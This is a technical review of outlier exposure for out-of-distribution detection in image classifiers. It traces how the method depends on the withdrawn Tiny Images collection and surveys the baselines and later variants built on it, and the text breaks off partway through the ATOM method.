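# Outlier exposure for out-of-distribution detection: its dependence on auxiliary outlier data and the reproducibility problems that follow

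## Detecting unfamiliar inputs before 2018

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when an input to a trained model is unlike its training data. For an image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, this mostly means picking out the pictures that belong to none of those classes. Outlier exposure (OE) is a training method for this task that dates from 2018. Researchers train the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated images. In work on small images, that collection was usually 80 Million Tiny Images (Tiny Images), which its creators withdrew in June 2020. The problem predates OE, as do the images and most of the measurements that researchers still report.

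CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs, has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, more photographs of the same kind are in-distribution (ID) data. Inputs that belong to none of the ten classes, or that come from a different source, are out-of-distribution (OOD) data. An ordinary classifier has one output for each class and cannot reject an input, so it assigns even a photograph of a house number to one of the ten classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give the example of medical diagnosis, where a confident wrong answer can keep a difficult case from reaching a doctor.

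Some OOD inputs are much easier to detect than others. SVHN, a set of small colour images of house numbers, looks nothing like CIFAR-10, and researchers call such inputs far OOD. CIFAR-100 is near OOD because its photographs have the same size and source as those in CIFAR-10 but belong to 100 other classes. The line between ID and near OOD can be arbitrary. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither covers pickup trucks, which have their own class in CIFAR-100. A CIFAR-10 classifier that labels a pickup "truck" with 99% confidence has therefore failed as an OOD detector, even though most people would accept the label. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, computed a statistical distance between CIFAR-100 and several sets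 of OOD photographs and found that detection tended to get worse as the distance shrank.

### Why confidence runs high

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

For three classes with logits of 5, 2 and 1, softmax gives the top class a probability of 93.6%. Doubling all three logits raises it to 99.7%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute much of the high confidence on unfamiliar inputs to softmax's fast-growing exponential. Small additions to the logits change the probabilities a lot, so the probabilities are rarely close to uniform, even for an input that belongs to none of the classes. When they fed random noise to a classifier trained on MNIST handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

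Slightly later, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, can assign probabilities arbitrarily close to 1 far from the training data. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. As an input $x$ is scaled up by a factor $\alpha$, it eventually stays in a single region, where the logits are $\alpha V x + a$ for a fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$. If no two rows of $V$ are identical, then for almost every $x$ one class has the largest entry in $Vx$, its lead over the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and its softmax probability tends to 1. Dividing the logits by a constant slows this convergence but does not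 prevent it.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, but image pixels lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, so the result is better read as an account of a tendency than as a proof about photographs. They also show that the tendency comes from the architecture rather than from classification itself. In a radial basis function network, where each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training points, all the logits fade to zero far from the data, so every class gets nearly the same probability. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), proves that a suitably built extra class removes the problem in ReLU networks, because it dominates the original classes far from the data.

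Classifiers can be highly confident on unfamiliar inputs, but Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence still tends to be lower there than on ID inputs. They proposed using the probability of the top class, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), to score how familiar an input is, and flagging any input whose MSP falls below a cutoff. This detector needs no retraining and no OOD data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the MSP as a baseline that was still not trivial to beat five years later.

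### AUROC and the two meanings of FPR95

Accuracy is a poor measure of such a detector. If 99 of 100 inputs are ID, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the detector scores a random ID input as more familiar than a random OOD input.

Suppose four ID images score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four OOD images score 0.97, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. Pairing each ID image with each OOD image gives 16 pairs. The ID image at 0.99 scores higher than all four OOD images, those at 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than three, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than two. The ID image therefore scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

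Only the order of the scores counts, which is why the MSP can do well even where confidence is high across the board. These are some of the results that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported:

| ID data | OOD data | AUROC | Mean MSP on the OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| MNIST | Letters in printed typefaces | 85% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
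| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |

The digit classifier gave noise 91% confidence, but the AUROC for separating digits from noise was still 90% because most real digits scored higher. The CIFAR-100 classifier gave scenes lower confidence than the CIFAR-10 classifier did, but separated them less well from in-distribution images, so a cutoff that suits one classifier cannot simply be reused for another. The CIFAR tests used scenes and noise as OOD data and did not include the harder pairing of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100.

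AUROC averages over all possible cutoffs, but anyone who deploys a detector has to pick one. FPR95 is the false positive rate at a single strict cutoff, the one that gives a 95% true positive rate. Papers differ on which inputs they count as "positive". *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which introduced OE, treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. Liang and colleagues, like many later papers, treat ID inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector lets through when it accepts 95% of the ID inputs.

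Swapping the positive and negative labels leaves AUROC unchanged but can change FPR95 greatly. For example, a detector might score 94 of 100 ID images at 0.9 and the other six at 0.2, and score all 100 OOD images at 0.5. Flagging everything at or below 0.5 catches every OOD image and raises six false alarms, so FPR95 as the OE paper defines it is 6%. Under the other convention, the detector must accept 95 of the ID images. This requires lowering the cutoff to 0.2, which also lets in every OOD image, so FPR95 is 100%. AUROC is 94% under both conventions. No formula converts one FPR95 into the other, because one depends on the OOD images with the highest scores and the other on the ID images with the lowest.

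Similar published figures can easily be mistaken for a successful replication. For the plain MSP on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.7% against one of their OOD sets, and Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich report 34.9% as an average over theirs. The two figures measure different errors, on different networks and different test images, and the corresponding AUROCs are 95.3% and 89.3%.

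### Tiny Images and the CIFAR sets

Both CIFAR sets are subsets of Tiny Images, the collection that later supplied the outliers for OE. In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman wanted to see how well simple matching against similar pictures could recognise objects, given enough pictures. They searched seven image search engines for each of the 75,846 non-abstract nouns in WordNet, a lexical database of English, and kept at most 3,000 images per noun. After eight months they had 97,245,098 images. They could not store that many at full size, so they shrank each one to 32 by 32 pixels as it arrived. Their tests had suggested that people can still recognise most scenes at that size in colour.

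They then deleted blank images and repeats under the same noun, which left 79,302,017 images under 75,062 nouns. They kept repeats under different nouns because finding them was too hard. Nobody checked the labels, which are just the search words that returned the images. Krizhevsky (2010), in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks on CIFAR-10*, calls them "very noisy".

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made the CIFAR sets by selecting images from this collection and relabelling them. Each set has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, for a total of 6,000 images per class in CIFAR-10 and 600 in CIFAR-100. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) describes the selection process for CIFAR-10. The dataset's creators used WordNet to list search words for each class, so "airplane" included "stealth bomber". They paid students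 to pick out the images that showed the class, checked the students' choices, and removed near-duplicates by comparing pixels.

Recht and colleagues found an exact copy of every CIFAR-10 image in Tiny Images, as expected, and found that CIFAR-10's creators had not exhausted the images under any search word. They took 250 of those words, which account for more than 95% of CIFAR-10, and followed the original labelling instructions to gather about 9,000 new candidates. From these they built a new test set of about 2,000 images. They had to go through every available image for only one word, "alley cat". Tiny Images therefore holds many more cats, ships and trucks than CIFAR-10 took from it, under unreliable labels.

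### ODIN and tuning on the test outliers

The best-known attempt to improve on the MSP before OE was ODIN, the method that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017. It leaves the trained network alone and changes how the score comes about. ODIN divides the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. It also alters the image slightly before scoring it:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(-\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\right)$$

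Here $S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)$ is the top softmax probability at temperature $T$. The formula moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises this probability. Liang and colleagues observed that this change tends to raise the probability more for ID images than for OOD images, which widens the gap between them.

The reported gains were large. For a CIFAR-10 DenseNet classifier tested against crops from Tiny ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet photo collection, distinct from Tiny Images), the share of OOD images accepted at 95% ID acceptance fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. For a Wide ResNet on the same test, it fell from 38.9% to 23.4%.

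These figures depend on how Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$. For each OOD test set, they held out 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$, kept the pair that gave the lowest error on those images, and scored the detector on the rest of the set. No image was used for both tuning and scoring, but the settings were still fitted to the kind of OOD input the detector was then tested on. In practice, nobody has 1,000 samples of inputs they failed to anticipate. Some of the biggest improvements came on synthetic noise. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the error on uniform noise fell from 88.3% to 0.5%, with settings chosen using a sample of uniform noise.

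Liang and colleagues reply that the choice of tuning images appears to matter little, citing an appendix experiment. ODIN has only two settings to adjust, which limits overfitting, so they may well be right about it. Still, their main results use the more favourable procedure, and ODIN was not the only method of its time to follow it. Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier together with an image generator and tuned both on samples from each test distribution. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich declined to compare their numbers directly with either method for this reason, and Hein and colleagues also deliberately avoided using separate settings for each test set.

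Liang and colleagues considered the more direct approach of adding OOD examples to the training set but rejected it. They argued that the possible OOD inputs are endless, so retraining would be intractable and might require enormous networks. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich later tried this approach using examples from Tiny Images, and kept their OOD test sets out of both training and tuning.

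## 2018: training on a large collection of outlier images

The endless variety of possible OOD inputs had deterred Liang and colleagues from training on OOD examples, but it rules out such training only if a classifier must see everything it should be unsure about. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether training on one broad collection of unrelated images would also make the classifier unsure about kinds of image missing from the collection. OE changes only the training, so the detector at test time is still the MSP with a cutoff and needs no extra computation.

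### How the training works

Researchers start with a classifier that they have already trained in the usual way, and train it a little longer with outliers added. For the CIFAR sets, Hendrycks and colleagues used a Wide ResNet, a common type of image classifier, and trained it for ten more epochs, or passes through the ID training set. Each training step takes a batch of labelled ID images and a batch from the outlier set, which needs no labels. The network computes class probabilities for both batches, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce

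$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[H(x')\big], \qquad H(x') = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the correct class $y$ gets a high probability. The second term applies only to outliers, and its $H$ is the cross-entropy between equal probabilities for all $K$ classes and the classifier's probabilities. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the image experiments.

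Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for "ship" and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes. The loss on this image is

$$-\tfrac{1}{10}\left(\ln 0.91 + 9\ln 0.01\right) = 4.15$$

If the classifier instead gives every class a probability of 0.1, the loss is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$, which is its minimum. With $\lambda = 0.5$, going from the confident prediction to the uniform one lowers this image's contribution to the total loss by 0.93.

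Almost all of the 4.15 comes from the nine tiny probabilities. The derivative of $H$ with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - 1/K$, which is 0.81 for "ship" and −0.09 for each other class. A small step against this gradient lowers the "ship" logit nine times as much as it raises each of the others, and the gradient is zero when all ten probabilities are equal. The same weights also have to classify the ID images, so the network can reduce both losses only by learning features that distinguish ID images from outliers. If the two groups overlap, the solution it converges to is a separate theoretical question.

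Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) had already trained classifiers towards equal probabilities in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They minimised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between equal probabilities and the classifier's predictions, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two agree. This divergence is $H - \ln K$, so for ten classes it differs from the OE loss by a constant 2.30 and has identical gradients. OE differed mainly in where the outliers came from.

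*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* replaces $H$ in the objective with a general outlier loss, because OE also works with models without classes, such as those that estimate how probable an image is. The survey also mentions concurrent work that explored a similar idea for small-scale image classification.

The number of outliers per step is a separate choice from $\lambda$. For CIFAR, the code that Hendrycks and colleagues released uses 128 ID images and 256 outliers per step. Ten epochs over 50,000 ID images therefore use about a million outliers, or a little over 1% of Tiny Images. For Places365, a large collection of scene photographs, they trained for five epochs with 512 outliers per step.

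Other implementations mix the data differently. The example code in *Outlier Exposure*, a documentation page for the software library pytorch-ood, combines CIFAR-10 and 300K Random Images (a filtered subset of Tiny Images) into one shuffled pool and draws batches of 64. Each batch contains on average nine ID images and 55 outliers. Two implementations with the same $\lambda$ can therefore train the network on very different numbers of outliers per ID image, and a paper that reports only $\lambda$ omits this ratio.

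### What OE improved

Hendrycks and colleagues averaged each classifier's results over ten runs and several OOD test sets. They used eight test sets for each CIFAR classifier: two kinds of random noise, synthetic blobs, photographs of textures, SVHN, two collections of scenes, and the other CIFAR set. FPR95 here follows the paper's own convention and is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images.

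| ID data | Outlier set | AUROC, MSP alone | AUROC with OE | FPR95, MSP alone | FPR95 with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Tiny Images | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

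Tiny Images has too low a resolution to provide outliers for Tiny ImageNet and Places365, whose pictures are larger than those in the CIFAR sets. Hendrycks and colleagues instead used ImageNet-22K, a version of the ImageNet photo collection with about 22,000 classes, and left out the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet benchmark. The CIFAR experiments depended on Tiny Images, though OE itself did not, and later papers most often compared their results with those experiments.

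The gains varied widely between test sets. When CIFAR-100 was the test OOD set for a CIFAR-10 classifier, OE raised AUROC from 87.9% to 93.3%, a smaller gain than the average but still useful. When CIFAR-10 was the near-OOD test set for a CIFAR-100 classifier, AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%, although that classifier's average rose by nearly 15 points. Much of that average gain came from the synthetic patterns. Across the other five test sets, average AUROC rose from 73.1% to 83.5%.

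A shortage of similar outliers can hardly explain the failure on CIFAR-10, because Hendrycks and colleagues removed only the CIFAR images from Tiny Images and left in many other pictures of cats, ships and trucks. Tiny Images also contains other pictures of the CIFAR-100 classes, so the classifier may have received contradictory training on those classes.

On Tiny ImageNet, classifiers trained with OE detected unfamiliar photographs better than noise. AUROC rose from 76.9% to 99.8% against scenes from Places365, and from 33.7%, well below chance, to 76.5% against Gaussian noise. The training outliers were all photographs, so the classifier apparently learned to detect unfamiliar photographs better than unfamiliar inputs in general.

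However, training on outliers could improve detection even when the test images did not resemble them. Training the SVHN classifier with pictures of everyday objects and scenes as outliers made it better at detecting emoji-like icons. In a preliminary experiment with MNIST digits as ID data, using Tiny Images as outliers also improved detection.

### Effects on accuracy

Training a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on outliers could make it less accurate at its original task. On CIFAR-10, the test error rose only from 5.16% for the ordinary network to 5.27% after OE fine-tuning. When Hendrycks and colleagues used outliers from the start of training, the error was 4.26%, and FPR95 fell to about 6%, compared with 9.5% for fine-tuning. They preferred fine-tuning for most experiments because it takes less time and sometimes less memory.

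These error rates are for clean test images from the same source as the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) examines covariate shift, where images still show one of the known classes but look different from the training images, such as a blurred photograph of a truck. It compares two CIFAR-10 classifiers of the same design, one trained normally and one trained with OE using TIN-597, an outlier set drawn from ImageNet. OE lowered accuracy on the shifted images by more than 10%.

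That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a classifier to cope with bad lighting or a new camera. The paper's explanation is plausible. OE trains the classifier to be uncertain about a very wide range of inputs, including some unusual but recognisable pictures. OE did improve detection on most of the paper's test sets with unfamiliar classes, though not when MNIST digits were the OOD images. One experiment with one outlier set does not establish how large the drawback is in general, but a low error rate on clean images cannot rule it out.

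### Real outliers against generated ones

Lee and colleagues had argued that the outliers should lie just outside the ID data, because covering the whole space of possible inputs would take far too many. They illustrated this with two classes of points on a plane and 100 outliers. When the outliers were scattered over a square 100 units wide, a small network remained overconfident near the two classes. When the same number were scattered over a square 40 units wide, the network was confident only at the classes and had low confidence everywhere else, including the rest of the larger square, where there were no outliers. They expected that with images, too, low confidence at the edge of the ID data would spread outwards.

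To produce such outliers, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) together with the classifier. In an ordinary GAN, a generator makes images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and the generator gradually comes to imitate the training data. Lee and colleagues changed the objective to

$$\min_G \max_D \; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{in}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_G}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big]$$

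Here $P_G$ is the distribution of generated images, $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real, $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution over classes and $\beta$ is a weight. The last two terms are the standard GAN objective and push the generated images to resemble the ID data. The first term favours images to which the classifier gives nearly equal class probabilities, which discourages the generator from producing typical members of the classes. Together, the terms should produce images at the edge of the ID data. The classifier is trained to give those images equal class probabilities.

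For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on scenes, this raised the share of OOD images detected from 14.0% to 39.1%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. Training required no real outliers, although Lee and colleagues tuned the settings on 1,000 images from each test OOD set.

Hendrycks and colleagues reran the method with its published code and default settings, and used a single network for all their test OOD sets. They then took the network that had trained with the GAN and fine-tuned it with OE. Average AUROC changed as follows:

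| ID data | MSP alone | With GAN outliers | With GAN outliers, then OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

The networks in the final column were trained with both real and generated outliers, so the column shows what real images add to generated ones, not how the two compare directly. But on CIFAR-10, OE without a GAN had reached 97.8% with a slightly different network, so the GAN probably contributed little. The default settings may have disadvantaged the GAN, though tuning it on each test set would have been no fairer.

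Hendrycks and colleagues did not attempt the comparison on Tiny ImageNet or Places365 because the GANs they used could not reliably generate such images. Their result therefore concerns an early kind of image generator on small images and does not rule out generated outliers in general.

### How many outliers, and how varied

OE does not seem to need a huge number of outlier images. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 images from Tiny Images worked almost as well as the much larger number they normally used. That is about 0.06% of the collection's 79 million images, and the same number as in CIFAR-10's training set.

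They measured the effect of variety with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common OOD inputs are in the test data.

The AUROC example had four ID images (scored 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60) and four OOD images (0.97, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30). Flagging images from the lowest score up gives precisions of 100%, 100%, 75% and 57% at the four OOD images, which average to an AUPR of about 83%. With five copies of every ID image, AUROC stays at 75% but AUPR falls to about 65%, because each ID image flagged before an OOD image now causes five false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues used five ID images for every OOD image, so random scores would give an AUPR of about 17%.

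For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they used different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as the outlier set:

| Outlier set | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| None (MSP alone) | 59.2% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5% |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3% |
| Tiny Images | 90.5% |

Adding classes beyond 50 barely helped. Hendrycks and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that diversity matters, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so 10 classes provide 5,000 images and 50 provide 25,000. The experiment therefore does not cleanly separate the effect of diversity from that of the number of images.

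Using CIFAR-10 as the outlier set for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved on the plain MSP. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the same number from Tiny Images was nearly sufficient. Both sets consist of web photographs from the same source at the same size. The most obvious difference is that CIFAR-10 covers ten kinds of object, while Tiny Images covers thousands.

Lee and colleagues had found a more extreme case when they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN's 73,257 house numbers as outliers. At 95% ID acceptance, the share of SVHN test images it caught rose from 13.7% to 99.8%, but the share fell from 13.6% to 9.9% for Tiny ImageNet and from 14.0% to 10.5% for scenes. An SVHN classifier trained with CIFAR-10 as outliers caught nearly everything in all four test sets, evidently because ten kinds of object are varied enough when the ID data consist only of digits.

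The exact CIFAR-10 figures deserve some caution because Lee and colleagues' classifier was about 80% accurate, and its AUROC on unseen photographs was below 50% even before they added outliers. Still, the classifier plainly learned to recognise house numbers and nothing broader.

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, later varied the number of outlier images and the number of outlier classes separately. They used CIFAR-100 as ID data and shrunken ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes as outliers. When they kept all 1,000 classes but used fewer images, the results of several methods changed little. When they fixed the number of images at 10% of the original set and used fewer classes, every method got clearly worse. This is the most direct evidence that variety matters more than quantity, at least within the range they tested.

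Yao and colleagues also show theoretically that an upper bound on the detector's error cannot rise when the outlier set gains new classes. Adding a new kind of outlier can only eliminate some of the detectors that perform best on the ID data and the existing outlier set, so the worst error on unseen inputs among those that remain cannot increase.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that the error bound does not rise, which does not guarantee that the actual error falls. The theorem also compares an outlier set only with a larger set that contains it. It does not apply to replacing Tiny Images with ImageNet, because neither collection contains the other.

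In a related task, far fewer outliers still can be enough. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, studied anomaly detection in which a single class, such as "airplane", counts as normal and all others as anomalous. Their network learns to separate normal images from outliers directly, without sorting the normal images into classes. On a set of 30 ImageNet classes, about 256 randomly chosen outliers were enough to beat the best earlier method, which had an AUROC of 91.6%. The full outlier set gave 97.7%.

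Training with one outlier image per class reached a test AUROC of 79.3%. However, those images were chosen by searching for the best test AUROC, so the result shows what is possible but a user could not repeat it. More outlier classes generally helped, although a single class already worked fairly well.

These numbers do not transfer directly to a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose ID data cover ten classes. When Liznerski and colleagues reversed the task, treating all classes but one as normal, they needed more outliers to do well. The number of outliers needed seems to grow with the variety of the ID data.

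Random photographs were also of little use for textures and factory defects, however many the network saw, because pictures of cats and trucks do not show how a scratched screw differs from an intact one. On pictures of manufactured parts, training with the full ImageNet-22K collection gave an AUROC of roughly 70%, compared with about 99% for a leading method that does not rely on such outliers.

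*AP-OOD* (2026) still describes OE as relying on a "large and diverse" auxiliary set, and notes that some users have only a smaller one. Its example is recordings of machines, where normal operation is easy to record but suitable outliers are scarce. Varied web photographs are much easier to obtain. Tens of thousands of them, across hundreds of subjects, would probably have worked nearly as well as all of Tiny Images in most of the 2018 CIFAR experiments.

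### Outliers that are too easy

Varied outliers do not help if the classifier can identify them by a superficial feature. Hendrycks and colleagues tried making outliers by adding noise to ID images. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern, which reduced the outlier loss without teaching it anything about what the pictures showed. It became no better at detecting new kinds of OOD input.

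Lee and colleagues also found that real photographs made better training outliers than synthetic noise for an SVHN classifier. They took this as support for using outliers close to the ID data.

Hendrycks and colleagues saw the same problem with real data in their text experiments. Detection improved considerably when they processed the outlier text to make it more like the ID text. Without that step, the network could tell the two sources apart by easily learned cues. For images, such a cue could be a difference in resolution, compression or cropping. A classifier might then have a low loss on all its training outliers and still be confident about an unfamiliar animal in a photograph whose format matches the ID images.

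Harder outliers do not always improve detection. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave extra weight to the outliers that were hardest for the classifier, detection improved on the hardest test images but became slightly worse on noise. Liznerski and colleagues found that when only one outlier image was used for training, images with colours similar to the normal class were often among the worst choices. A single outlier close to the normal class may provide little information about other kinds of outliers, whereas a large, varied set can include both near and far examples.

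Tiny Images suited the CIFAR sets unusually well as a source of outliers because the CIFAR images came from the same collection. The classifier had few differences in file format or image processing to help it tell outliers from CIFAR images. A replacement can match the variety of Tiny Images with far fewer pictures, but its creators have to reproduce the similarity in format and processing deliberately.

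## 2019 to 2022: later methods on the same images and what they share

After 2018, several groups kept Tiny Images as the outlier set but changed the loss or how they picked outliers from it, and each reported better detection than OE. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) worked out what an ideal classifier would learn from several of these losses. They found that the answers were closely related and that the methods performed similarly when trained in the same way.

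### Confidence control

Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced OE's cross-entropy on outliers with a sum of absolute differences and added a term for the ID images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda_1\Big(A - \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max_k p_k(x)\big]\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_{x'\in D_{\text{out}}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big|\tfrac{1}{K} - p_k(x')\Big|$$

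Here $A$ is the classifier's accuracy on its training images. For an outlier with a probability of 0.91 for "ship" and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes, the inner sum of the last term is 0.81 + 9 × 0.09 = 1.62. The sum is zero when all ten probabilities are equal. Papadopoulos and colleagues first tried to lower only the largest probability, but another class's probability could then become the largest and need lowering in the next epoch. Penalising all the probabilities at once solved this problem.

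The middle term keeps the average confidence on ID images close to $A$. A new network has low accuracy, so they first trained the classifier normally, fixed $A$ at the accuracy it had reached, and only then fine-tuned with the full loss. These are their averages over eight OOD test sets, where FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images:

| ID data | Training | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
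|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No outliers | 89.3% | 34.9% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier term only | 96.7% | 8.9% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both terms | 98.4% | 6.6% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | No outliers | 73.1% | 62.7% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier term only | 91.6% | 26.8% | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Both terms | 91.8% | 28.9% | 73.1% |

OE had reached AUROCs of 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on CIFAR-100. The full loss beat both, but on CIFAR-10 the new outlier term alone did worse than OE, so the change of distance cannot explain the gain there. Papadopoulos and colleagues also fine-tuned for 15 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100, while the OE figures came from ten epochs. They call the loss of accuracy insignificant, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but generous for CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points.

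### Energy fine-tuning

Softmax discards some of the information in the logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give a top probability of 93.6%, and so do logits of 8, 5 and 4. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that distinguishes the two cases, the energy:

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

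The energy is about −5.07 for the first set of logits and −8.07 for the second, and a lower energy means the input is treated as more familiar. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an ordinary classifier gave a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number almost identical MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but the images' energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

Energy works as a score for an ordinary classifier, but Liu and colleagues also used outliers to widen the gap. They add the following term to the classification loss, with a weight of 0.1:

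$$\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{out}}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]$$

The first part penalises ID images whose energy is above the margin $m_{\text{in}}$, and the second penalises outliers whose energy is below the margin $m_{\text{out}}$. With margins of −23 and −5, an ID image at −11.19 adds 0.1 × 11.81², or 13.9, to the loss, and an outlier at −7.11 adds 0.1 × 2.11², or 0.4. An image adds nothing once its energy is on the right side of the margin, so training does not push the energies apart indefinitely.

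Liu and colleagues chose the margins on validation data. They list −3, −5 and −7 as candidates for $m_{\text{in}}$ and four values from −15 to −27 for $m_{\text{out}}$, but the two lists appear to be swapped. With the values as printed, neither part of the loss would penalize an energy of −10, so training would create no gap between the energies of in-distribution images and outliers. Anyone reimplementing the method from the text has to notice this.

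The method otherwise used OE's fine-tuning settings and Tiny Images with the CIFAR images removed. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, it accepted 3.3% of OOD images across six test sets on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.5% for OE, and 47.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 58.1%. Accuracy barely changed.

The six test sets did not include the other CIFAR set. In a separate test with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of 94%, close to the 93.3% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for OE.

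### A background class and harder outliers

A simpler option is to give the classifier one extra output, a background class, and label every outlier with it. The classifier then learns $K+1$ classes with the ordinary classification loss, and the background class's probability is the OOD score. In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) combined this with a way of choosing more useful outliers, arguing that most randomly chosen ones are too easy to improve the detector.

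Before each epoch, Chen and colleagues draw 400,000 images from Tiny Images and sort them by the probability that the current network assigns to the background class, from lowest to highest. The first images in the list are therefore the ones the network is most likely to classify as ID. They skip a fraction $q$ of the list and train on the next 100,000 images. For CIFAR-10 they set $q$ to 0.125 and used the images ranked 50,001 to 150,000. For CIFAR-100 they set it to 0.5 and used those ranked 200,001 to 300,000.

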